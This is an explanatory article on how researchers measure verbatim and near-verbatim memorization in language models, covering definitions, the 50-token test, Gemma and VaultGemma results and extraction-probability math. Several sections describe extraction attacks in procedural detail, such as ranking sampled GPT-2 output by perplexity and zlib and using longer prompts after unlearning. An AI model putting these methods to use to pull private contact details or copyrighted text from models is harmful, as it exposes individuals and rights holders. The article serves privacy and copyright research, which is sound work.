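# Measuring verbatim and approximate memorization in language model outputs

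## What memorization, extraction and regurgitation mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of existing writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the program predicts that writing well. A trained model mostly produces new wording, but it sometimes reproduces passages of its training text, word for word or with small changes. These passages can range from a sentence to most of a book. Researchers measure this copying for reasons that include privacy, copyright and the need to judge whether an AI-written text is original.

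This vocabulary causes confusion. On December 27, 2023, *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that OpenAI's models had "memorized" its articles. The newspaper showed GPT-4 continuing a *Times* investigation of New York's taxi trade for several paragraphs, with only scattered changes. OpenAI replied that this was misuse and that ordinary users don't do it. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay written for lawyers, points out that people in this debate talk past one another because they don't separate what a model contains from how someone got it out.

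### How a model produces text

Models work with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens (the prompt), a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In Cooper and Grimmelmann's example, "time" gets the highest probability after "once upon a". A separate procedure then picks one token and adds it to the end, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer text. Repeating these steps is all it takes to produce a whole essay. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole continuation.

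The procedure for picking each token is called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time. Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same chatbot can give different answers to the same question. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and draws from those tokens.

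The choice of decoding method can determine whether a copy appears at all. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much more extraction risk do we find*, prompted Meta's Llama 1 13B with the start of the "careless people" passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Greedy decoding returned the rest of the passage with an ellipsis where the book has a period. Under top-k sampling with k set to 40, that version had a probability of 14.8 percent, and the book's exact text had a probability of 14.3 percent. Greedy decoding therefore never produces the exact text from this prompt, but top-k sampling produces it about once in seven attempts.

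A model's training corpus is the text that developers train it on. The main corpus for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, holds 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages with some academic papers, according to *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026), which built on the 7-billion-parameter version. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each token in the corpus, given the tokens before it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) observe in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that a model could do this task perfectly by memorizing what follows every passage in the corpus. Real models come nowhere near this, but they do reproduce particular passages exactly. Average performance hid these exceptions. Models on average predict their training text hardly better than new text, and for years many people took that as proof that large models don't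 memorize.

Training on the corpus produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the first half of a news story, it will write a second half. Developers train the base model further to get a chat model, which answers requests. The *Olmo 3* (2025) report lists three steps for its chat version: training on example instructions and replies, training on preferences between replies, and reinforcement learning. The example set for the first step has about 2.15 million items and is very small compared with the original corpus.

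Since a chat model starts from the base model's weights, it can contain the same memorized text but output much less of it. Cooper (2026) notes in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that chat models tend not to emit training text under the standard tests, but that further training or specially built prompts can get around this. A low score for a chat model may therefore reflect how it tends to respond more than what it has memorized. A high score for a base model is also weak evidence of what a chatbot's users will see.

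### Three terms and a sonnet

Cooper and Grimmelmann define the three terms by how the text gets out.

- **Memorization** is a property of the model. A model has memorized a piece of training text if someone could reconstruct an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model, by any means, including means that nobody has invented yet.
- **Regurgitation** is an event in the output. The model generates such a copy, whether or not the user wanted one.
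- **Extraction** is regurgitation on purpose. A user sets out to make the model generate the copy, and succeeds.

Every extraction is thus also a regurgitation, and every regurgitation shows that the model had memorized the text, because the copy didn't come from the prompt. But a model can memorize text without regurgitating it, and it can regurgitate text that no one was trying to extract. Extraction and regurgitation may therefore differ only in the user's intent. The *Times* complaint alleges that the models produced near-exact copies but doesn't specify whether anyone prompted them with that goal, an omission Cooper and Grimmelmann think is strategic.

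To measure memorization, researchers usually define it in terms of probability. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes it as the encoding of specific training sequences in a model's weights, such that the model assigns them very high probability. Because the sequences must be specific, knowing a fact, a spelling or an author's style doesn't count. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, completed an address on Main Street in San Francisco with a correct zip code, which Carlini and colleagues call memorization only "in some abstract form". Retelling the plot of a novel in new words isn't evidence of memorization in this sense either, even if the model learned the plot from the novel.

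Shakespeare's first sonnet is a good test of the definitions. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab had a model that continued the sonnet when given its opening lines. After they applied "unlearning", a procedure meant to remove chosen text from a trained model, it responded to the same opening with only unrelated lines. But when they gave it more of the poem, it produced the words that came next.

If nobody had tried the longer prompt, the model would still have memorized the sonnet, since there was a way to get it out. But there would have been no regurgitation, because none of the poem would have appeared in an output, and no extraction, because nobody would have got the model to produce it. Trying the longer prompt made this a case of extraction. If a user had pasted in the same lines to ask about their punctuation and got the rest of the poem as well, that would have been regurgitation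 without extraction.

Cooper and Grimmelmann compare text that a model has memorized but never regurgitates to the pages that Google Books holds back. Google's database contains scans of every page, but its search shows only snippets, and it permanently withholds one complete page in ten. A chatbot's operator can similarly hold back memorized text with a filter that checks each output before the user sees it.

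A memorized passage can be too improbable to extract in practice. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, consider a passage that a model generates with a probability of one in 10²¹ on each attempt. At a thousand attempts a second, reaching a 95 percent chance of generating it at least once would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. A probability around this size can still be evidence of memorization if the model assigns lower probabilities to comparable text that was not in its training data.

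If a model outputs a long copy of a text that wasn't in the prompt, that is strong evidence that it memorized the text. A failed attempt to extract a text doesn't show that the model hasn't memorized it, and Cooper and Grimmelmann know of no method that can guarantee that a model has not memorized something in its training corpus.

The literature uses these terms more loosely than the definitions above, so two papers can report different rates of "memorization" without disagreeing. The Stanford AI Lab treats "verbatim memorization", "extractable memorization" and "eidetic memorization" as synonyms. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) uses "regurgitation" for text that someone extracted by attacking the model, and "non-adversarial reproduction" for copying in reply to ordinary requests. This is nearly the opposite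 of the distinction in the lawyers' essay.

### Discoverable, extractable and k-eidetic

Researchers infer from a model's outputs what text its weights encode, because nobody can yet read that text directly from the weights. Their methods differ in what the tester starts with.

In one kind of test, the tester splits a passage from the training corpus into a prefix and a target suffix, gives the model the prefix, and checks whether it produces the suffix. In an example from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), the corpus contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model's most likely continuation of "My phone number is" is "555-6789", the number counts as extractable with four words of context. The prefix and suffix are usually 50 tokens each. Cooper puts 50 tokens at roughly 37 words, though this varies with the text and with how a model splits words into tokens.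 In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) call a suffix that the model reproduces in this test *discoverably* memorized.

An attacker who has never seen the corpus doesn't know a passage's prefix, so he has to invent prompts and see what comes out. Nasr and colleagues call a piece of training text *extractably* memorized if someone without access to the corpus can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues have since proposed a stricter definition. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, stresses that "discoverable" and "extractable" describe ways of retrieving text. The same passage can be both.

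*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) calls discoverable memorization a loose upper bound on total memorization and the yield of extraction attacks a loose lower bound. The lower bound holds because an attacker can't extract more than the model has memorized. The upper bound is more doubtful because it assumes that no prompt elicits a memorized text better than its true prefix. In the *Gatsby* example, greedy decoding from the true prefix fails to produce the exact text, even though the model gives that text a high probability.

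Carlini and colleagues call a string *k-eidetic memorized* if it is extractable from the model and appears in at most k documents of the training corpus. The name comes from eidetic, or photographic, memory, the ability to recall something after seeing it once. Because k counts documents rather than repetitions, a phone number that appears thirty times on one web page and nowhere else has k = 1.

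Memorization is more worrying when k is low. Spelling a common word counts as memorization too, but the word appears in millions of documents and reproducing it harms nobody. Hardly anyone would expect a model to retain a private person's name and phone number from a single page. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) still uses the definition, with a test set of 100-token sequences that each occur only once in the corpus. However, k describes the corpus as much as the model, and nobody can work it out from an output alone.

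Carlini and colleagues also noticed that their definition of "extractable" was too broad. A model can repeat a sentence given in the prompt, so any sentence would count as extractable. They addressed this by using only short prompts.

### Starting from a source, starting from an output

Researchers can measure memorization in two directions. They can start from a source text and test whether the model outputs it, as the discoverable test does, or start from an output and check whether it has a source. Attackers without access to the corpus also need the second check to find out whether the text they got from the model is training text. Carlini and colleagues did this by searching the web by hand.

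*ParaPO* (2025), a study of how to train models to copy less, uses both directions. Its targeted test gives the model 64 tokens of a known web text and compares the model's continuation with the text's next 32 tokens. Its untargeted test has the model write stories, poems and speeches, and measures how much of the output consists of 11-grams (runs of eleven consecutive words or tokens) that overlap with existing text.

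Someone checking a long AI-written text for copying needs to start from the output. Suppose an editor receives a forty-page report that a contributor wrote with a chatbot. She wants to know whether any passage in it already exists elsewhere, but she has no source to test and can't guess which of the corpus's many millions of documents to try. Prompting the model with excerpts from a thousand famous books would show only whether it can continue those books from their own words, and the report came from a different prompt. The contributor may not know whether anything was copied either. Aerni and colleagues warn that people who believe a model's output is new may pass on copied fragments without realizing it.

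Most research nevertheless starts from the source text. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) states that memorization evaluations mostly measure whether models can be made to reproduce training text, not whether they do so when nobody is trying to make them. This is partly because the field grew out of computer security, where the worst case matters most. The people with the most at stake also tend to have the source text already, as the *Times* did. Finally, the test is convenient because it needs one known passage and one comparison.

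Tracing an output back to the training data requires a corpus to search. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that shows which pieces of a model's reply occur word for word in the full training corpus. This is possible only because the developers of the OLMo models publish their training data. Most developers don't, even when they release the weights. The size of the corpus is also an obstacle. Barmina and colleagues' searchable index of Olmo 3's pre-training corpus occupies 52 terabytes and took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time to build.

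When a model's training data was secret, Aerni and colleagues searched ten terabytes of public web text instead. That text leaves out private sources and anything newer than the snapshot, so the search undercounts what a model reproduces from its training data. The undercount is partly acceptable to the editor, because a paragraph in her report that already appears on someone's website is a problem whether or not the model trained on that page.

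## Testing whether a model continues a known passage word for word

### Attacks that start without a source

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues carried out the first extraction of training text from a large language model, GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages. OpenAI had released the model but not the pages, so the researchers sampled text freely from the model and then tried to identify which passages were copied from the training data.

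"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" describes an experiment that generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens each from GPT-2 and sorted them by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the token probabilities, so it is 1 if the model predicts every token with certainty and 2 if it gives every token a probability of one half. Copies of training text should score low, and the lowest-scoring samples included the whole MIT software license and the user guidelines of a streaming site called Vaughn Live. But they also included many samples in which GPT-2 only repeated a phrase, such as "I love you".

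A better ranking had to separate text that is easy for any model to predict, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, from text that is easy only for a model that has memorized it, such as a stranger's phone number. Carlini and colleagues used six scores, four of which compared GPT-2's perplexity on a sample with another measure. Two of these used the perplexity of smaller versions of GPT-2, which have less room to memorize. The third used zlib, a compression program that shrinks repetitive text a lot but a phone number very little. The fourth checked whether GPT-2 predicted the sample much worse when it was put into lowercase. The fifth score was perplexity alone, and the sixth was the lowest perplexity in any stretch of 50 tokens, which can catch a short copy inside new text.

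The attackers also varied how the samples began. One set of 200,000 had no prompt. A second set began with very random token choices that became less random over the first 20 tokens, and a third began with five to ten tokens of web text. The attackers ranked each set by six scores, which gave 18 rankings, and took 100 candidates from near the top of each. They searched the web for all 1,800, and OpenAI compared them with the training data. These checks identified 604 distinct memorized passages, about one candidate in three. For samples with no prompt, plain perplexity yielded 9 copies in 100 candidates and the zlib comparison yielded 59. The best combination, zlib with web-text openings, yielded 67.

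Most of the 604 memorized passages found in GPT-2's output were news, log files, licenses and similar public text, but 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. We can't tell from this total how much GPT-2 had memorized, because people could check only a small part of its output by hand.

In 2023 Nasr and colleagues replaced hand checking with a computer search. They prompted nine open models that had public training corpora with random five-token fragments of Wikipedia and generated a billion tokens from each. They searched each corpus using a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the text that lets a computer find any string quickly. They counted a match when 50 consecutive tokens of output appeared word for word in the corpus. Depending on the model, between 0.16 and 1.44 percent of the generated tokens were part of such matches, and the output contained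 between 365,000 and 2.9 million distinct matching 50-token strings.

For models whose training data was secret, the researchers searched nine terabytes of public web text instead. They found about 166,000 different matching strings in GPT-2's output. This count isn't directly comparable with the earlier 604, since one long passage contains many overlapping strings and the new attack generated more text. Still, Nasr and colleagues concluded that the old attack had worked far better than anyone could verify by hand. They also extracted training text from ChatGPT, although its ordinary replies had seemed to contain almost none.

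These models are all old now, and the figures are of historical interest. The attacks also remain a weak way to measure memorization because the result depends on how much text the attacker generates. Pythia 1.4B, a small research model, at first yielded more distinct passages than the larger GPT-Neo 6B, but then it started to repeat itself and GPT-Neo overtook it. A test that stopped at a billion tokens would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

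### The 50-token test

Discoverable extraction tests whether a model can continue a known passage from its training data. In the most common form, the tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and lets it generate 50 more by greedy decoding. The passage counts as extracted only if all 50 generated tokens match the passage's last 50 tokens.

The tester prompts the model with the openings of thousands of passages from its training data and reports the share that it continues word for word, often called the memorization rate. Because every prompt in the test is training text, a rate of 1 percent doesn't mean that 1 percent of a chatbot's replies are copies.

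*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* established the test in 2022, mainly on the GPT-Neo models and their training corpus, the Pile. It fixed the suffix at 50 tokens and varied the prefix. In the Pile, which includes computer code as well as prose, 50 tokens average 127 characters or 25 words, more than a typical English sentence.

The best argument for a 50-token threshold came a year later from Nasr and colleagues. To find a length at which two texts would not match by accident, they looked for overlaps between older text and news articles written after the big training corpora were complete. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. Fifty tokens is a cautious threshold for ordinary news prose, but it is less safe for lists, number sequences and stock phrases, which a model can complete without having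 memorized them.

A model can sometimes complete a passage it has not memorized. "Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" (2022) tested how often this happens by giving the same prompts to GPT-2, which had not trained on the Pile. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent. Most of GPT-Neo's score therefore came from memorization, but it would have completed a few percent of the passages without it.

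The case for a 50-token prefix is weaker. In the 2022 study, GPT-Neo 6B completed 33 percent of the test passages from 50 tokens and 65 percent from 450. The shorter prefix takes less compute and is closer to what a user might type, but it misses about half of the passages the model can complete from the longer one.

The exact comparison also misses copies. A single changed comma makes a passage fail, so many testers now allow a small edit distance. The model may also copy a

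different document from the expected one, because the same 50 tokens can occur in several places in a corpus with different continuations, and the test accepts only one. Among passages that occurred about 100 times, the model gave the expected suffix in 15.8 percent of cases, but in 32.6 percent its output, together with the prefix, appeared somewhere in the corpus. Searching the whole corpus for every output took too much computation to do routinely.

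Nasr and colleagues compared the test with their own free sampling on GPT-Neo 6B. The test had found 5,010 memorized passages in their comparison set. Several hundred billion tokens of free output contained 1,799 of these, plus 618 that the test had missed. An attacker without the corpus can therefore recover much of what the test finds, but the test's count isn't a true upper limit on what can be recovered. The researchers suspect that the test missed passages because it used greedy decoding.

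The choice of passages matters at least as much as any of these settings. Testing the entire Pile would have taken more than 30 years on one graphics processor, so the 2022 study used two samples. For one, every passage was equally likely to be picked. For the other, the researchers grouped passages by how often they occurred and took 1,000 from each group, so that heavily repeated text had as much weight as rare text. The 33 percent above comes from this second sample. From the first, they estimated only that the same model had memorized at least 1 percent of the Pile. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates from 0.1 to 10 percent of training sequences, a range that is hard to interpret without knowing how each tester picked the passages.

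### What developers publish

Developers are well placed to run this test because they have the training data. Google has published results for several generations of Gemma, its family of models whose weights anyone can download. *Gemma* (2024), the report on the first generation, describes discoverable memorization as a reasonable upper bound on memorization and finds rates similar to those of Google's earlier PaLM models. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports much lower rates for the second generation. Gemma 2 reproduced less text with small differences allowed than Gemma 1 reproduced exactly.

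The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) continues the series, applying the 50-token test to training text sampled uniformly across data sources. It counts both exact copies and copies within an edit distance of 10 percent. Gemma 3's rates were well below those of all earlier models in the comparison. The 4, 12 and 27 billion parameter versions differed only slightly, and the 1 billion parameter version memorized less. An automatic detector found no personal information in the copied text. The report shows the rates only in a bar chart with a logarithmic scale, so exact percentages aren't available.

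Near-verbatim copies make up a growing share of the remaining memorization. They outnumbered exact copies by about 1.5 to 1 for the first Gemma and by about 24 to 1 for Gemma 3. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which covers Google's larger commercial models, also reports that near-verbatim copying is more common than exact copying and has fallen over time. A developer who published only the exact rate for a recent model would leave out most of the copying the test can detect.

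The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) gives no memorization rate, so readers can't tell from it whether the decline from Gemma 1 to Gemma 3 continued. The developers state that they filtered the training data to reduce "the risk of recitation", but they don't report whether the filtering worked.

The developers of Apertus, a pair of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, inserted passages from Project Gutenberg books into the training corpus, repeating them up to 128 times, and later prompted the models with between 50 and 5,000 tokens of each. *Apertus* (2025) reports no memorization at any repetition count or prefix length. The developers credit Goldfish Loss, a training method that skips some tokens in each passage so that the model never learns the whole sequence. They knew how often each passage occurred, so the result covers repeated text, at least for books and up to 128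 copies. This makes it easier to interpret than a finding of no memorization in a uniform sample.

### VaultGemma's zero percent

Google released VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters, in September 2025. Its developers trained it with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can affect the finished model. At each training step, they capped how much a single example could change the model and added random noise to the total. This made the model less capable, and *VaultGemma* (2025) compares its abilities to those of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

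The differential privacy guarantee covers training sequences of 1,024 tokens, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Adding one sequence to the training data can multiply the probability of any outcome, such as the model completing a certain passage, by at most e² (about 7.4) and then add at most δ. If the passage is so arbitrary that a model would practically never produce it by chance, the probability of extracting it stays below roughly one in nine billion.

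VaultGemma's developers tested it for memorization on about a million passages, sampled uniformly across their data sources. The model completed none of them, either exactly or within 10 percent. Every other Gemma model had a detectable rate of memorization, including Gemma 2, which trained on the same mixture of data.

However, the guarantee protects each sequence separately. If a passage occurs in several training sequences, each copy counts as a new example, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. If we apply the guarantee once per copy, the ceiling for an arbitrary passage rises to about one in 50,000 with seven copies and passes 100 percent with thirteen, at which point it rules nothing out. This calculation may be too pessimistic. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) proves for a related measure that multiplying ε by the number of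 copies overstates their effect. But the guarantee still gives no useful limit for a notice that thousands of websites have pasted into their pages.

Uniform sampling is unlikely to reveal memorization of text that is repeated many times. VaultGemma's corpus contains 13 trillion tokens, or about 130 billion passages of 100 tokens. If a notice occurs 10,000 times, a uniform sample of a million passages has only about a one in thirteen chance of including it. Most of the sample will be text that occurs once or a few times, which even ordinary models seldom memorize.

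Even for the corpus as a whole, finding no copying in a million passages is compatible with a true rate of up to about three in a million (at 95 percent confidence), or 390,000 of 130 billion passages. The result does show that VaultGemma memorized less than the other Gemma models, since the same test detected copying in all of them. It is also consistent with the guarantee for text that occurs once, but it is weak evidence about text with many copies.

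Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested VaultGemma on passages they considered likely to be memorized. They chose 15,000 passages from a public benchmark based on the Pile. By their account, each passage occurs at least five times there, has only one possible continuation and doesn't just repeat itself. After converting the passages to VaultGemma's tokens, they had 14,460 left and ran the usual test on those.

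| Model | Exact copies | Within 10 percent edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% |

With five attempts per passage and some randomness in the decoding, VaultGemma's exact rate rose to 9.8 percent. When the researchers lengthened the suffix to 75 tokens, the rate fell to 4.3 percent. They conclude that private training reduces memorization by about 30 percent but doesn't eliminate it. That figure is rough because the Gemma 2 model in the comparison is twice VaultGemma's size, and larger models memorize more.

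It is less clear how much of the 7.6 percent is memorization. Diwan and colleagues didn't have Google's training data, so they couldn't confirm that it contained the passages or count the copies. The repetition count for the Pile is also in dispute. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* used passages from what appears to be the same benchmark and states that each occurs only once. Diwan and colleagues also didn't test a model that had never seen the passages. In the 2022 study, GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of the Pile passages without having trained on the Pile. That test set was different and contained more trivial text, but the result is close enough to 7.6 percent that a control is needed.

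Under VaultGemma's privacy guarantee, the chance of extracting an arbitrary passage that occurred in only five training sequences would be below one in two million. VaultGemma completed about 1,100 passages. If Google applied the method correctly, nearly all of these must have had many more copies in Google's corpus or been predictable without memorization. Many copies are plausible, since five web pages that Google sampled seven times each would make 35.

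One of the published examples points to memorization. Given half of a cryptographic hash, a random-looking string of characters, VaultGemma produced the other half, which no model could guess. But the hash comes from code that web developers paste into their pages to load a common software library, and the guarantee doesn't protect that kind of text. Another example, the standard opening code of an iPhone app, is also boilerplate.

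Diwan and colleagues also gave VaultGemma 200 short prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names. Two of the outputs matched real people. One gave a council employee's full name and web address, an email address that exists, and a phone number with the right country code. The researchers warn that this isn't calibrated evidence of memorization, and with first names as common as Mark and Sarah, some matches could be coincidence.

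Google could resolve most of this with data it already has. It would need to count how often each passage occurs in VaultGemma's training sequences, test equal numbers of passages at each count (as the 2022 study did), and report the count at which the memorization rate first rises above zero.

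## The probability that a passage will be generated

The greedy 50-token test gives each passage a pass or a fail. But most users of a language model get sampled text, and for them the relevant measure is how often the model produces a passage. A passage that fails the greedy test can still come up quite often, as the *Gatsby* example showed.

### Where greedy decoding goes wrong

Greedy decoding doesn't always find the most probable passage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, give an invented example. A 50-token continuation can start with one of two tokens, the first with a probability of 99 percent and the second with a probability of 1 percent. At each of the remaining 49 steps, the most probable token has a probability of 1 percent if the continuation started with the first token and 99 percent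 if it started with the second. Greedy decoding chooses the first token and produces a continuation with a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁸, missing the one that starts with the second token and has a probability of 0.6 percent.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, found real cases where greedy decoding misses a passage that sampling can generate. They used Pythia 12B, a larger relative of the Pythia model above. For one passage from the training data, greedy decoding got the first 36 of the 50 target tokens right. The correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding chose a different one and the rest of its output diverged from the source. If it had chosen the correct token, it would have generated the rest of the target exactly. Under top-k sampling (k = 40), the model completes the passage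 correctly 16.2 percent of the time. The greedy output differed from the source in 16 percent of its tokens, so even a test that allows an edit distance of 10 percent would have missed the passage.

The greedy test can also overstate how likely a passage is to be generated. If each of 50 target tokens is the most probable at its position but has a probability of only 60 percent, greedy decoding completes the passage every time. A user who samples from the model's full distribution has about an 8 in a trillion chance of generating it.

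### Computing the probability without generating anything

The *extraction probability* of a passage is the chance that a model generates the target suffix in one attempt, given the prefix and a stated way of sampling. It is the product of the probabilities of the suffix tokens, each given the prefix and the suffix tokens before it. For a 50-token suffix s₁, s₂, …, s₅₀:

P(suffix | prefix) = P(s₁ | prefix) × P(s₂ | prefix, s₁) × … × P(s₅₀ | prefix, s₁, …, s₄₉)

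A tester can compute the extraction probability in a single pass through the model. The tester gives the model the whole passage, prefix and suffix together, and the model computes the probability of every possible next token at every position. At each suffix position, the tester adjusts these probabilities for the sampling method and looks up the one for the token that comes next in the passage. Multiplying these 50 probabilities gives the extraction probability. The technique is called teacher forcing, because each prediction starts from the true text so far, even where the model would probably have chosen another token. It takes much less computation than sampling thousands of continuations and counting the copies.

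In practice, testers add the logarithms of the probabilities, because a product of many small numbers can become too small for a computer to store. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) uses this sum as its measure of memorization.

Hayes and colleagues checked the shortcut on 250 Wikipedia passages. They generated 1,000 continuations of each with Pythia 6.9B, and copies appeared about as often as expected from the computed probabilities. Teacher forcing is also faster than the greedy test, which must generate the suffix one token at a time. Cooper and colleagues scored 10,000 passages with Pythia 1B in two and a half minutes on four graphics processors. The same pass also works for other sampling settings, since these only change how the tester processes the model's output.

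The method needs the model's token probabilities, which outsiders can compute for models with downloadable weights but often can't get for commercial chatbots. It scores only one exact text at a time, so it can't directly give the probability of a near-verbatim copy, which could take a huge number of forms. The result also holds only for the prefix the tester used. *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Tiwari and Suh, 2024) found that testers could extract more on average with longer prefixes and larger models, but that between 30 and 42 percent of individual passages were easier to extract with a shorter prefix or a smaller model.

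The product works for other kinds of language model too. Diffusion language models don't have to generate text from left to right, so *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) multiplies together each token's probability at the step where the model fills it in.

### Longer passages are less probable

Each extra token multiplies the extraction probability by at most one, so exact copies become less likely as they get longer. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a 50-token suffix has a probability of 0.61. For 1,000 tokens, or about 740 words, the probability is about 0.00004. For an even chance of reproducing all 1,000 tokens, the average token would need a probability of about 0.9993.

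Extraction probabilities should be compared only between suffixes of the same length. Because token probabilities are multiplied, an extraction probability of 0.1 percent requires a geometric mean of about 0.87 per token over 50 tokens, but about 0.993 over 1,000. This mean can also hide one unlikely token. A suffix with 49 tokens at 0.999 and one at 0.17 has a probability of only 0.16, almost entirely because of that one token.

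A model can have a low probability of reproducing a long passage exactly and still copy most of it. If the model gave each source token a probability of 0.99 and returned to the source after every slip, it would make about ten slips in 1,000 tokens. Almost all of the text would be copied, but a test for an exact match of the whole passage would not detect it.

### The chance of at least one copy

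A user who doesn't get a passage on the first attempt can try again. If the extraction probability is p, the chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one copy is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95 percent chance of generating the passage at least once, the number of attempts n must be at least log(0.05) / log(1 − p). The table gives this number for several extraction probabilities, and the average number of attempts needed to produce the first copy, 1/p.

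| Extraction probability | Average attempts to first copy | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.162 | about 6 | 17 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 299 |
| 0.002 | 500 | about 1,500 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | about 3,000 |

A passage with a probability of 0.5 and one with a probability of 0.002 may both count as extracted, but the second takes 250 times as many attempts to generate on average, a difference the greedy test can't show.

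The formula assumes that every attempt starts afresh from the same prompt with the same settings. Asking a chatbot to try again in the same conversation breaks this assumption, because its earlier replies become part of the prompt. The attempts can come from different people. If a thousand people each enter the same prefix, a passage with a probability of 0.002 will appear about twice.

### What Hayes and colleagues measured

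Hayes and colleagues used this formula to define a passage as *(n, p)-discoverably extractable* if n attempts have a probability of at least p of producing its exact suffix at least once. Here, p is the minimum probability over all n attempts, not the probability of extraction in a single attempt. The greedy test is the special case where n = 1 and p = 1.

The main experiments tested GPT-Neo 1.3B and four sizes of Pythia on 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of the Pile, the dataset these models were trained on. Each test used a 50-token prefix, a 50-token suffix and top-k sampling with k set to 40. Other experiments tested Pythia on Wikipedia and computer code, and Meta's Llama and OPT models on web text that may have been in their training data.

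Pythia 2.8B had memorized 1.3 percent of the emails by the greedy test. The highest rate under the new definition, with no limit on the number of attempts, was 9.04 percent, nearly seven times as high. For Pythia 12B, the two rates were 3.07 and 16.07 percent.

With few attempts, the new rate can be lower than the greedy one. For Pythia 2.8B, matching the greedy rate took about 17 attempts at a required chance of 50 percent and about 169 at 99.9 percent. Any choice of n and p sets a minimum extraction probability, which is about 4 percent in both cases. The share of emails that met this minimum was 1.3 percent, the same as the share that passed the greedy test. The new rate is higher than the greedy rate if the minimum is set below 4 percent, and lower if it is set above.

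The sevenfold increase depends on extremely small probabilities. When only emails with at least a 90 percent chance of being extracted within 500,000 attempts were counted, the rate was 4.4 percent, just over three times the greedy rate. That rate includes emails with an extraction probability as low as one in 217,000. About half of the emails in the 9.04 percent had even lower probabilities, and hardly any user would see those copies. Cooper and colleagues call this kind of maximum "a very loose upper bound" on the extraction of memorized text.

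Other researchers measured smaller increases. Tiwari and Suh, who tested Llama and OPT independently, found that the usual extraction rate understates the leakage from sampled output by a factor of up to 2.14. Barmina and colleagues generated ten continuations for each of about 1,000 prompts. With Olmo 3, 1.28 percent of the continuations matched the next 50 tokens of the source, and 1.8 percent of the prompts produced at least one match. These prompts produced a match in about seven of the ten attempts on average. A single attempt would therefore probably extract most of the passages that ten attempts can extract from this model.

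The choice of test can also change which model appears to have memorized more. Pythia 1B had memorized more of the Enron emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B by the greedy test, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate by the probabilistic test at every number of attempts, given the same required chance. A developer who used only the greedy test would have wrongly concluded that Pythia was the riskier model for users who sample repeatedly.

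### Settings that change the result

Temperature is a setting that makes the token probabilities more or less even before sampling. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. Lower temperatures favor the most probable tokens, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 to about 0.67 and 0.33. A low temperature therefore helps to extract a passage if each of its tokens is the most probable one at that point, but makes it harder to generate a correct token that is only the second most probable.

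Top-k sampling has a similar trade-off. A small k raises the probabilities of the tokens that remain, but if one target token is outside the top k, the whole suffix has a probability of zero. In the Enron test with Pythia 2.8B, Hayes and colleagues found that about 1.5 percent of the emails had an extraction probability of at least 10 percent when k was 2. When k was 40, the share was below the greedy rate of 1.3 percent. With more attempts, sampling with the larger k extracted more emails.

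The maximum of 9.04 percent also depends on k, because it is the share of emails in which all 50 suffix tokens were among the model's top 40 at their positions. Without a cutoff, every suffix would have a probability above zero, and the maximum would be 100 percent. A maximum rate is therefore hard to interpret without the sampling settings, and it isn't a natural limit on what the model has memorized.

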